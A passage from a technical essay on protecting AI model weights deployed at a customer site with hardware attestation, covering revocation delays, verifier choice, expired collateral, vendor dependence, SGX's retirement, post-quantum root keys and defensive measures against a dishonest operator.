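| Standard tables, cache keeps files until they expire | 0 | 365 | 30 | 1 | 396 |
| Standard tables, cache refreshes daily | 0 | 365 | 1 | 1 | 367 |
| Early tables, cache keeps files until they expire | 0 | 0 | 30 | 1 | 31 |
| Early tables, cache refreshes daily | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With the standard tables, Intel's twelve-month delay makes up most of the total, so improving the cache hardly shortens it. Once the developer switches to the early tables, the cache causes nearly all of the remaining delay.

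Even two days may be too long if the hospital is dishonest, since it can exploit the flaw before the next check. A short delay gives better protection against an outsider who needs time to break into the hospital's systems, and it pushes an honest but slow hospital to install the update.

#### A stolen key found after thirty days

Suppose somebody copies the server's PCK on day 0. The developer discovers this on day 30 and tells Intel, which publishes a new revocation list 12 days later. The 12-day figure comes from Intel's response to TEE.fail. As before, the software needs permission once a day.

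| Arrangement | Detect | Publish | Cache | Next key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache keeps the list until it expires | 30 | 12 | 30 | 1 | 73 |
| Cache refreshes daily | 30 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 44 |

The choice between early and standard tables makes no difference here, because Intel offers only one edition of the revocation list.

The daily permission does not stop the thief either. A forged report lets the thief receive the key in their own software, which can be written not to renew the permission or delete anything. The thief therefore obtains the first version of the model on the day they use the key.

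A revocation can still protect later versions of the model. Suppose the developer releases an improved model on day 60, encrypted with a new key. If the cache keeps its old list until it expires, the verifier may not receive the revocation until day 72, so the thief can get the new model too. With daily refreshes, the verifier has the new list by day 43 and rejects the thief's request.

The 30 days for detection are also optimistic, since a careful thief may never arouse suspicion. Changing the cache settings does not shorten the time to detection.

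The total delay differs somewhat for other vendors. A cached response from Nvidia's OCSP service lasts about a day, so caching adds little. For AMD firmware, the developer itself has to read a bulletin and raise the minimum version, and the time this takes replaces the wait for a table.

### Who should run the verifier

Intel lets anyone verify a quote and choose which checks to apply. The choice of verifier determines who controls steps 3 and 5 of the path, and often step 2.

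| Who runs it | Advantage for the developer | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Controls collateral, policy and timing | Has to keep the service current and available |
| Chip vendor | Gets new tables at once | The vendor judges its own product |
| Cloud company | Little work for workloads in that cloud | Default rules may be old, and other sites may not qualify |
| Customer | Works without an outside connection | The suspected attacker controls the result |

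A developer's own verifier can download collateral directly from Intel and store it where the hospital cannot tamper with it. But if the verifier goes down, models at every customer may fail to start.

*Intel's verification service* avoids the twelve-month delay because Intel applies each new TCB recovery to its results as soon as it publishes one. The developer can still write its own policy. However, Mihalcea points out that an outside verifier, such as Intel's, can see which machines attest and when, which could reveal where the developer's customers are.

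Microsoft's verifier, Azure Attestation, checks quotes, applies policies and signs results inside an SGX enclave, which Microsoft says keeps its own staff out of those operations. The collateral it uses can still be out of date. Microsoft's *Custom TCB baseline enforcement for SGX attestation (preview)* warns that the default minimum may lag behind Intel's latest so that customers do not suddenly fail attestation. Microsoft's *Expired SGX Attestation Collateral from Azure THIM* gives an example in which Azure supplied table number 14 when Intel had reached 16. Customers can choose to enforce a newer minimum for SGX.

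Azure's verifier is also a poor fit for the hospital. Microsoft does not support SGX attestation outside Azure, because the service that supplies the collateral covers only Azure's own confidential computing machines.

#### Why a customer's verifier gives little protection

A hospital can use its own verifier to check, for example, that a server is sound before sending it patient records, but that verifier does little to protect the developer from the hospital.

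According to the IETF, anyone who can change a verifier's policies, reference values or vendor statements can compromise the whole process. The hospital could load an old table, loosen the policy or set back the clock so that an expired list looked valid. It could also sign a passing result without checking the quote. Intel (2024) warns about this in its guide to software that applies such policies. That software did not run inside an enclave, so on an unprotected machine a malicious user could change the signing key or the result.

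The same guide expects the platform's owner to write the policy and the platform's users to audit it. Here, the hospital would set the security standard for its own server.

Intel suggests running the verifier software in a confidential virtual machine. The developer would then have to attest the verifier before trusting its results, much as *EnclaveX* has users attest its key service before they give it their policies. But this check needs a second verifier, outside the hospital's control and with current collateral, because a hospital that has stolen its server's signing key can forge the report about the local verifier as easily as the report about the model. The developer might as well use the second verifier to check the model's server directly.

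### When collateral is missing or expired

On 22 May 2025, a company could not start its services because Azure's cache was supplying expired attestation collateral. Curtis (2025), in *Azure THIM has expired*, reported that the collateral dated from 2023 and that attestation was failing with an expired-certificate message. The certificate for Intel's table-signing key had been due to expire the day before, and a customer had already asked Intel about its replacement. That expiry probably caused the failure, and it was unrelated to any flaw in the company's servers.

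A verifier that refuses expired collateral can end up rejecting every machine at once, including patched ones. Accepting expired collateral keeps models available but lets a dishonest operator hide a revocation.

| Rule | During an accidental outage | What a dishonest operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse missing or expired collateral | New models do not start, and running ones stop at their next deadline | Stop its own model |
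| Accept it without a limit | Models keep working | Block downloads and hide a revocation indefinitely |
| Accept expired files for a fixed time | Models survive a short outage | Hide a revocation for that much longer |

Intel's software supports the third rule with a setting for how many seconds past its expiry date a file is still accepted. A developer who allows three days would enter 259,200, which raises the worst-case cache lifetime from 30 days to 33.

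Each new revocation list has a higher number than the last, and the developer can also set a minimum number that the verifier will accept. After learning that Intel has revoked a stolen key, the developer would set the minimum to the number of the first list that includes that key. The verifier could then accept that list for a few days after it expired, while rejecting an earlier, unexpired list without the revocation.

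It makes sense to be stricter about the first key than about later permissions. Refusing the first key delays the start but keeps the weights encrypted. Refusing a later permission stops a model that doctors may be using, and it protects less because the weights have already been in the server's memory. A developer could require current collateral for the first key, then tolerate a short outage unless it has a specific reason to suspect the server.

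### Accepting outdated machines within limits

Current collateral may show that a server is out of date. A developer may decide to accept such a server for a while, since an honest hospital needs time to install an update. Intel advises that any policy accepting the OutOfDate status should limit that acceptance in one of three ways. The table applies these limits to the server that met the requirements of TCB-R 20 (12 August 2025) but not those of TCB-R 21.

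| Limit | Rule | Result for the server |
|---|---|---|
| Grace period, here seven months | The date of the server's TCB level plus seven months must not have passed | Passes until 12 March 2026 |
| Minimum date, here 12 August 2025 | The date of the server's level must be no earlier | Passes until the developer raises the date |
| Allowed advisories | Every advisory that still applies must be on the developer's list | Passes only if the developer has accepted all the flaws in question |

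The grace period starts from the date of the level the server already meets, not from the disclosure of the new flaw. A seven-month period therefore gives the hospital only 30 days to respond to TCB-R 21. If the server had also missed TCB-R 20, it would have failed before TCB-R 21 began. A minimum date does not change automatically, so a developer who forgets to update it could accept the same outdated server for years.

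Allowing particular advisories makes sense when a flaw does not affect the model, for example because the software does not use the faulty feature. But this approach depends on a complete list of advisories, which Intel's library has not always returned.

The seven months come from a sample policy that Intel publishes for its own service. A comment in the code says that the server must have an acceptable status and be within the time limit, but the code accepts either one, which matches Intel's explanation of the policy. The time limit check ignores the status, so a developer who copies the sample should add a rule against Revoked, which Intel's 2024 guide says a policy should never accept.

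These limits matter only if the verifier uses the early tables or a service that applies new recoveries immediately, because the server would still count as UpToDate under the standard tables.

### Certificates issued before the revocation

A revocation can also invalidate evidence from machines the developer no longer uses. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes using TEEs to certify facts about proprietary software without revealing it. The hospital might want such evidence about the developer's product, in which case the developer is the party that might cheat.

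In Imamura's system, a builder compiles the secret source code inside a TEE and signs a statement linking the code to the measurement of the finished program. An auditor tests the code inside a TEE and signs the results. The auditor can also examine model weights, for instance by measuring how well a model resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text to take over the model. The hospital can then check that the program or weights on its server are the ones that passed the test.

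The developer creates these certificates once, before deployment, and shows them to many customers. They contain no nonce because they are meant to record a completed job, not to prove that a machine is sound today. But each is an attestation report, so its signature is only as reliable as the TCB of the machine that made it.

If that TCB turns out to have a flaw, a customer cannot tell whether the auditor ran the test or somebody used the flaw to forge the result. Updating the machine does not help, because the old certificate will always show the old version numbers. Imamura concludes that a certificate issued under a revoked TCB must fail, and that the developer must repeat the work on a repaired machine to get a new certificate.

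For an audit of model weights, this means rerunning the benchmark on a GPU with confidential computing. For a build, it means recompiling the program. If the new program's measurement differs from that of the program running at the hospital, the developer has to install the new version there. If the build process always produces identical bytes, the developer only needs to replace the certificate.

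An Intel recovery usually marks old versions OutOfDate rather than Revoked. An old certificate therefore fails only if the hospital's verifier refuses that status, and even then it keeps passing for a year under the standard tables. A policy that tolerates outdated servers would also keep old certificates accepted for longer, so the hospital may want a stricter rule for certificates than for running machines.

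Imamura also recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud company, host the builder and the auditor, because TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access can steal a signing key cheaply. A developer who hosted the auditor could steal the key and forge a favourable test result. If Intel later revoked the stolen key's certificate, both the forged results and the developer's genuine results from that machine would fail verification.

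A public ledger might keep some genuine certificates usable after a revocation. Imamura notes that the ledger could record when the developer registered each certificate. If investigators knew when the key was stolen, a customer could reasonably keep trusting certificates registered before the theft. The registration date is less useful for a firmware flaw, because the flaw was in the machine before anyone disclosed it.

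## What developers depend on vendors for, and what they can do themselves

A model developer can choose its own verifier, policy and deadlines, but only the chip vendor can sign firmware for the hospital's processor and certify the processor's keys. The vendor sells its chips to server makers and cloud companies, and through them to the hospital. The developer may not be a customer at all, although it loses most if the vendor is slow.

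| Job that only the vendor can do | Where its interests match the developer's | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Signing repaired firmware | A known flaw hurts sales | Server makers and clouds want months to test a fix before the public hears of the flaw |
| Certifying keys | Both want certificates to go only to genuine chips | The vendor serves every owner of a genuine chip, including a dishonest one |
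| Publishing revocations | Forged reports make the product less credible | A revocation disables something that a customer paid for |
| Deciding which attacks count | Both want protection that people believe in | Each attack the vendor accepts as its problem is one it has to fix |
| Setting the support period | Both want popular chips to stay secure | Old chips bring in little money, and their replacements bring in more |

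### Who hears about a flaw first

According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, Intel starts each TCB recovery. Developers are usually among the last to learn that a recovery is coming. When AMD fixed Fabricked, server makers had the firmware at least 120 days before an outside developer knew which SVN to require.

The secrecy gives honest operators time to patch before attackers read about the flaw. But an operator who gets the new firmware early can work out what changed by comparing it with the old version, which the developer's policy will still accept. A developer can shorten the time that the old version is accepted by requiring the newest public firmware, whether or not a bulletin explains it.

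Vendors also have to find out about flaws. Intel used to pay up to $100,000 for a report. *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw* (Downing, 2026) reports that these payments appear to have stopped without explanation and that the replacement programme offers no rewards. University groups and Google will probably keep reporting what they find, since they publish it anyway, but people who look for flaws for a living now have less reason to report them to Intel.

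### Asking for a revocation

Suppose the developer finds its model on sale, suspects that the hospital copied the attestation key from its server, and asks Intel to revoke the certificate. Intel would be disabling part of a server owned by its customer's customer, on the word of a company with which it may have no contract. Intel can reasonably ask for proof, because if it granted every request, a competitor could shut down the hospital's model by requesting a revocation.

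Proof is hard to get, however, because a thief will not forge quotes in public as the TEE.fail researchers did.

Intel, AMD and Nvidia do not appear to have published any terms that promise a model developer early notice of a flaw, or revocation of a particular chip on request, though private contracts may contain such terms. A large developer buys or rents enough chips for its own data centres to have some bargaining power. It could ask for notice under embargo, a named contact, and a written standard for the evidence needed to revoke a chip, with a deadline for the revocation.

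The public terms offer much less. Intel (2026) provides the November edition of its TDX module specification "as-is" and does not guarantee that the interfaces in it will exist in any future product. Such disclaimers are routine among chip makers, but interfaces do get withdrawn. In a post on its customer forum, Intel moved the retirement of versions 2 and 3 of its certificate service from 30 April to 13 May 2026. Verifiers using those versions had received the TEE.fail revocation six months earlier. A verifier that still relied on them after 13 May would have needed another source for its next revocation list, and a developer who didn't read the forum might have noticed only when the stored list expired.

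Cloud providers are in a stronger position. On 18 November 2026, Intel (2026) announced a wider collaboration with Microsoft on Azure's infrastructure, including its security capabilities. A developer who rents from Azure may benefit from what Microsoft negotiates. But Microsoft operates the servers, so it would bear the burden of a policy that cut off unpatched ones quickly.

### Which attacks the vendor will fix

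Vendors decide which attacks they take responsibility for. The best-known exclusion is Intel and AMD's refusal to cover physical attacks, but software attacks can be excluded too. In April 2026, researchers from the University of California San Diego, CISPA and Google published TDXRay, an attack in which a malicious host infers data from a confidential virtual machine by observing shared resources such as the processor's cache. Intel replied in *TDXRay* (2026) that the architecture permits this observation and that software inside the TEE can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidance, which leaves the defense to the software's developers.

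This matters less for model weights than for users' prompts. In many models, the order in which the software reads the weights does not depend on their values, so watching that order reveals little about them. The order can, however, depend on the words in a prompt. At the hospital, the prompts belong to the operator anyway, so the developer's main task is to ensure that the code handling the weights' key does not reveal the key in the same way.

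Vendors also compete on how few flaws they have. In its platform security report, Intel (2026) advertises that AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities in confidential computing firmware than Intel did from 2023 to 2025. This is weak evidence about which chips are safer, because the figure depends on how many people were looking for flaws and what each company agreed to count. A vendor could improve its figure by narrowing its threat model or discouraging reports.

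### The end of SGX

On 9 October 2026, Intel announced that Diamond Rapids would be its last generation of Xeon processors with SGX. Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s and focus on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. The Diamond Rapids processors are due in 2027 (Roach, 2026, *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo*).

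Intel's decision to drop SGX mostly reflects what suits cloud companies. Antipov (2026), in *Конец эпохи SGX*, explains that programmers have to rewrite an application to run part of it in an SGX enclave, while TDX runs existing software in a protected virtual machine. Microsoft, Google, IBM, Alibaba and Volcano Cloud already sell services based on TDX, which Antipov counts among the main arguments for dropping SGX. LeMagIT (2026), in *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique*, interprets the announcement as an implicit admission that AMD had made the better choice for hosting companies.

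This also concerns developers whose models already run under TDX, because TDX still depends on SGX enclaves to sign its quotes. Intel therefore needs another way to sign them on later processors, and it has probably started building one. Intel lists a draft specification from February 2026 for a quoting extension to the TDX module. In June, an Intel engineer submitted 17 Linux patches for what *Enable DICE-based TDX Quoting Extension* (Xu, 2026) calls "in-kernel Quote generation". Neither Intel's list nor the patch titles describe the extension as a replacement for the SGX enclave, though it is hard to see what else would replace it.

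In DICE, each stage of startup derives a key from a device secret and a measurement of the next stage. If Intel applies it in the usual way, updating the TDX module would also change the signing key. That would be an improvement, because today a recovery that changes only the module, such as TCB-R 21, does not replace a stolen PCK. But a flaw in the module, like those Google found, might then also expose the signing key.

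Either way, the developer will have to update its verifier to handle a new kind of quote while still accepting the old kind from older servers. Anyone who runs a verifier or key service inside an SGX enclave, as Microsoft does with Azure Attestation, will eventually have to move it. Intel has published a guide to moving to TDX and confidential containers, but the move leaves the owner with more software to check. Antipov notes that a confidential virtual machine contains a whole operating system, while an enclave can be a small piece of code.

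The end date also affects the hospital's next server. A Diamond Rapids server bought in 2027 might have only four or five years of SGX support, depending on what Intel means by "the early 2030s." A developer signing a contract longer than that should decide in advance who pays for the replacement.

### What replacing a root key would take

Every certificate in these chains depends on the vendor's root key. Intel's root certificate is valid until the end of 2049, but theft of the key or a large quantum computer could force an earlier replacement. The chains use elliptic-curve or RSA signatures, and a large quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one. US officials have urged a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist such attacks, though The Record reported in December 2026 that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

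A replacement would involve at least five changes:

1. The vendor creates a root key of the new type and uses it to sign new intermediate certificates, revocation lists and version tables.
2. Each chip gets a signing key of the new type. Intel and AMD derive their keys from a secret in the fuses, and new firmware could probably derive a different kind of key from the same secret. Nvidia's fuses hold the GPU's identity key itself, so older GPUs may be harder to convert.
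3. The chip stops accepting firmware that carries only an old signature. Otherwise a forger could sign malicious firmware and have the chip derive the new key for it. On some existing chips, the code that checks the signature is in the silicon and cannot change.
4. Report formats make room for longer signatures. AMD's report reserves 512 bytes for the signature, while the shortest signature under ML-DSA, the main US post-quantum standard, takes 2,420.
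5. Every verifier adds the new root certificate and, later, deletes the old one.

Only the developer can complete the last step, which is deleting the old root from its own verifier. An ordinary revocation list is not enough, because anyone who can forge the old root's signature can also forge the list. As long as the verifier accepts both roots, a forger can use the weaker one. But deleting the old root locks out every server that cannot use the new chain, and the hospital might have to buy new hardware.

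Intel has made progress on parts of this. Its platform security report describes memory encryption and microcode authentication as ready for post-quantum threats, which bears on the third step, but according to Antipov, Intel is still working on post-quantum support for TDX. New guidance from the Trusted Computing Group already defines a post-quantum-ready Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records how a computer started. Buyers can use that specification to test a seller's claim before they pay, as Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* (2026) reports. A developer could ask Intel, AMD and Nvidia for a similar definition for attestation.

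The developer writes the software at both ends of the exchange that delivers the weights' key, so it can switch that exchange to post-quantum encryption now, without waiting for a vendor. This part of the change is urgent because the hospital can record the encrypted message when the key service sends it, and recover the key if a quantum computer can break the encryption in ten years. Forged signatures are a less urgent threat because a forgery is useful only while some verifier still accepts it.

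### What AI developers have published

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's 2025 paper contains the most detailed public design for protecting weights with attestation. Google's arrangement for running Gemini on customers' own Blackwell servers is the closest to the hospital's. OpenAI's May 2024 post, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, argued for GPUs that can attest to their own state, so that weights stay encrypted until an authorised GPU loads them.

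Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp use confidential hardware to protect users' data from the company that runs the model. Apple said in June 2024 that Private Cloud Compute runs on servers with Apple's own chips. Because Apple designs the chips and operates the service, it can stop trusting a server without asking another company. A developer on Intel, AMD or Nvidia hardware has to ask the chip vendor to revoke trust in the server or refuse the server through its own policy.

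Customers can't tell from a system's written design how its key service will behave during a revocation, so they should ask which edition of Intel's tables the system uses, how old a revocation list it accepts, and whether a running model has to stop when its server fails a check.

### What a developer can do alone

| Measure | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter version rules | Staff to follow every bulletin, and lockouts of honest but slow operators | Undisclosed flaws, and reports forged with a stolen key |
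| List of permitted chips | A record of every chip, updated after each repair | Theft of a permitted chip's key |
| List of banned chips | Very little | Any theft that nobody has noticed |
| Separate key for each machine | A separately encrypted copy of the weights for each server | The first theft from any one server |
| Evidence of location | Running the model in a cloud that supports it | A dishonest data centre |
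| Checks rooted in two vendors | Two sets of rules, and two services that can fail | In most designs, a flaw in either chip |
| Independent verifier | A service to build, secure and keep running | False reports with genuine signatures |

Maintaining *version rules* takes more work than it may seem. For Genoa alone, AMD's bulletins gave developers reason to raise a minimum version at least four times between February 2024 and April 2026. Strict rules can also cut off service to owners who are not at fault. A 60-day limit would have locked out more than half the products of the slowest manufacturer in the SGX.Fail survey.

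Separate keys for each server, similar to those SGX.Fail recommended to CyberLink, make a leaked key easier to replace, but a thief who decrypts one copy still has the model because every copy contains the same weights. Separate keys also let the developer cut off one server without disturbing the others, and they stop a key stolen from one hospital from opening a disk taken from another. For 200 servers and a 600-gigabyte model, the developer would have to prepare and deliver 120 terabytes of distinct files, which is a nuisance but much less expensive than training the model.

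#### Lists of chips, and connections that end somewhere else

According to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), an Intel quote contains the Protected Platform Identifier, which is unique to the processor and available to every confidential virtual machine on it. AMD reports signed with a VCEK include a chip ID, and each Nvidia GPU has its own certificate. A developer can record these when the hospital installs the server and refuse attestations from any other hardware.

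Such a list would have protected developers faster than Intel's revocation did after TEE.fail. The bot's quotes carried the identity of the researchers' server, which no developer would have listed, so a developer with a list would have been safe from them on the first day. A list also reduces the threat from second-hand processors, unless one ends up in the hospital's server. To rule that out, the developer could buy the server new, record its chips and ship it to the hospital, but it would then have to supply and repair hardware.

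The list helps only if the machine that passes the check is the one that receives the secret. Many systems combine the check and the delivery of the secret in attested TLS, which adds an attestation report to the protocol that encrypts ordinary web connections. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert such a connection to a compromised machine without the client noticing. None of the seven ways the researchers tested of tying the report to the connection prevented a relay in which the client verifies a legitimate server and then encrypts its data for a malicious one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

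In the hospital's case, the developer could check a report from the permitted server, correctly find the chip on its list, and then send the weights' key to a different computer in the next room, which the check did not cover.

The developer can make this harder by encrypting the weights' key for the virtual machine whose report passed, as in the key-release sequence described at the start, instead of relying on the connection for secrecy. A second machine that receives the message then cannot decrypt it. The chip ID has to come from the same report, because a separate lookup would reopen the gap. Even then, an operator who copies the virtual machine's private key, which TEE.fail suggests is possible, can decrypt the message anywhere.

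SC Media reports that the IETF's SEAT working group is using formal verification, or mathematical proofs about a protocol's behaviour, as it writes its standards. Until the standards are finished, a developer who buys a key-release product should ask whether the secret stays safe if the connection ends at the wrong machine.

#### Evidence of location

Sardar's attack exploits the fact that a report proves what software is running but not where. Rezabek and colleagues, most of them at Flashbots, a company in the Ethereum ecosystem, try to supply the missing evidence. Their design, Data Center Execution Assurance, adds a statement from a TPM whose certificate comes from the cloud provider. On a server that the customer rents whole, it works roughly like this:

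1. The TPM measures the server's startup, and an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology extends the measurements to the hypervisor.
2. The host gives the virtual machine a virtual TPM and locks its signing key to those measurements, so the key is available only if the expected host software started.
3. As the virtual machine starts, the TDX registers and the virtual TPM both record what it loads.
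4. The verifier checks the Intel quote and the TPM's statement, then compares the measurements in the two.

The comparison is meant to stop an operator from presenting an Intel quote from one machine with a TPM statement from another. Rezabek and colleagues prove that the design remains secure even if the host's software is malicious, and report that its overhead on Google Cloud is practical. AMD's SEV-SNP cannot support the scheme yet because it lacks registers that record what a virtual machine loads after launch. Some Azure-style arrangements can't support it either, because an extra software layer beneath the virtual machine causes the two sets of measurements to cover different things.

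The design treats the data centre as a trusted third party. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain by opening its own servers. This seems reasonable for a large cloud protecting an ordinary customer's data. The argument is weaker for the weights of a leading model, which might be worth more to a rival or a government than one customer's trust is worth to the cloud company. It is also weaker against a bribed technician, who would profit personally while the company bore the losses.

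It doesn't directly help in the hospital case, because no cloud company can vouch for a server in the hospital's basement. The developer would have to persuade the hospital to run the model in a cloud, but the hospital wanted the model in its building so that patient records would stay there.

Intel has taken up a similar idea. Its document list includes Platform Ownership Endorsements, last updated in December 2025, which let a remote party establish who physically controls a server, to reduce the risk of physical attacks. Intel still excludes those attacks from its threat model, so it seems to be leaving the judgement to relying parties. An endorsement could help the developer expose a forger who claims to be in a trusted data centre. It would not reveal an attack by the hospital on its own server, because it would correctly name the hospital as the party in control.

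#### Two vendors

Whether a second vendor adds safety depends on how the developer combines the checks. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of two TEEs has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the other:

chance that at least one fails = 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%

chance that both fail = 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

A developer would like the second figure but gets the first in the usual design, which pairs an Intel or AMD processor with an Nvidia GPU, because the decrypted weights pass through both chips. Requiring two valid reports catches more unpatched machines, but an attacker who breaks one chip still gains just as much.

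Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper describes an alternative in which only the GPU can decrypt the weights. This removes the processor from the calculation and leaves about 5%. Someone with a stolen Intel key would then receive a message that only a genuine GPU could open. To preserve this advantage, the GPU would have to keep the decrypted weights from the software that controls it, but in current designs that software runs on the processor and shares encryption keys with the GPU.

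Rezabek and colleagues' combination of TDX and a TPM check comes closer to providing an independent second check, because Intel and the cloud provider vouch for different things. They note that if the TPM check fails to protect the developer, the ordinary guarantees of TDX still apply.

#### Independent verifiers

Intel (2024) compares four kinds of verifier in a set of slides. It rates the development effort as medium for a service that the developer builds with Intel's library, and low for the other three, which are services from the cloud provider, the application vendor or an independent party. All but the cloud provider's service separate the verifier from the operator. Intel's example of an independent service is Intel Trust Authority, which is independent of the hospital but belongs to Intel.

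A verifier that accepts several vendors' chips contains code specific to each vendor, and a bug in any of it can compromise the whole service. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) moves that code out of the verifier. Each report includes or points to a small program that checks it. The verifier runs the program in a sandbox and includes the program's hash in the signed result, so developers can accept only programs they have approved. For AMD reports, this added less than 3 milliseconds of delay when the host accelerated the cryptography.

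This could let a developer support a new kind of Intel quote, or any vendor's move to post-quantum signatures, by approving a new checking program without changing the verifier. The developer would still have to read the program or trust the vendor that wrote it.

But Sadri Sinaki and colleagues assume that a TEE cannot produce a valid report with false contents. The Fabricked and DDRop attacks produced such reports on genuine chips, and someone with a stolen attestation key can produce them without a genuine chip. A verifier with better code and an honest operator would still accept those reports, as Intel's own service would.
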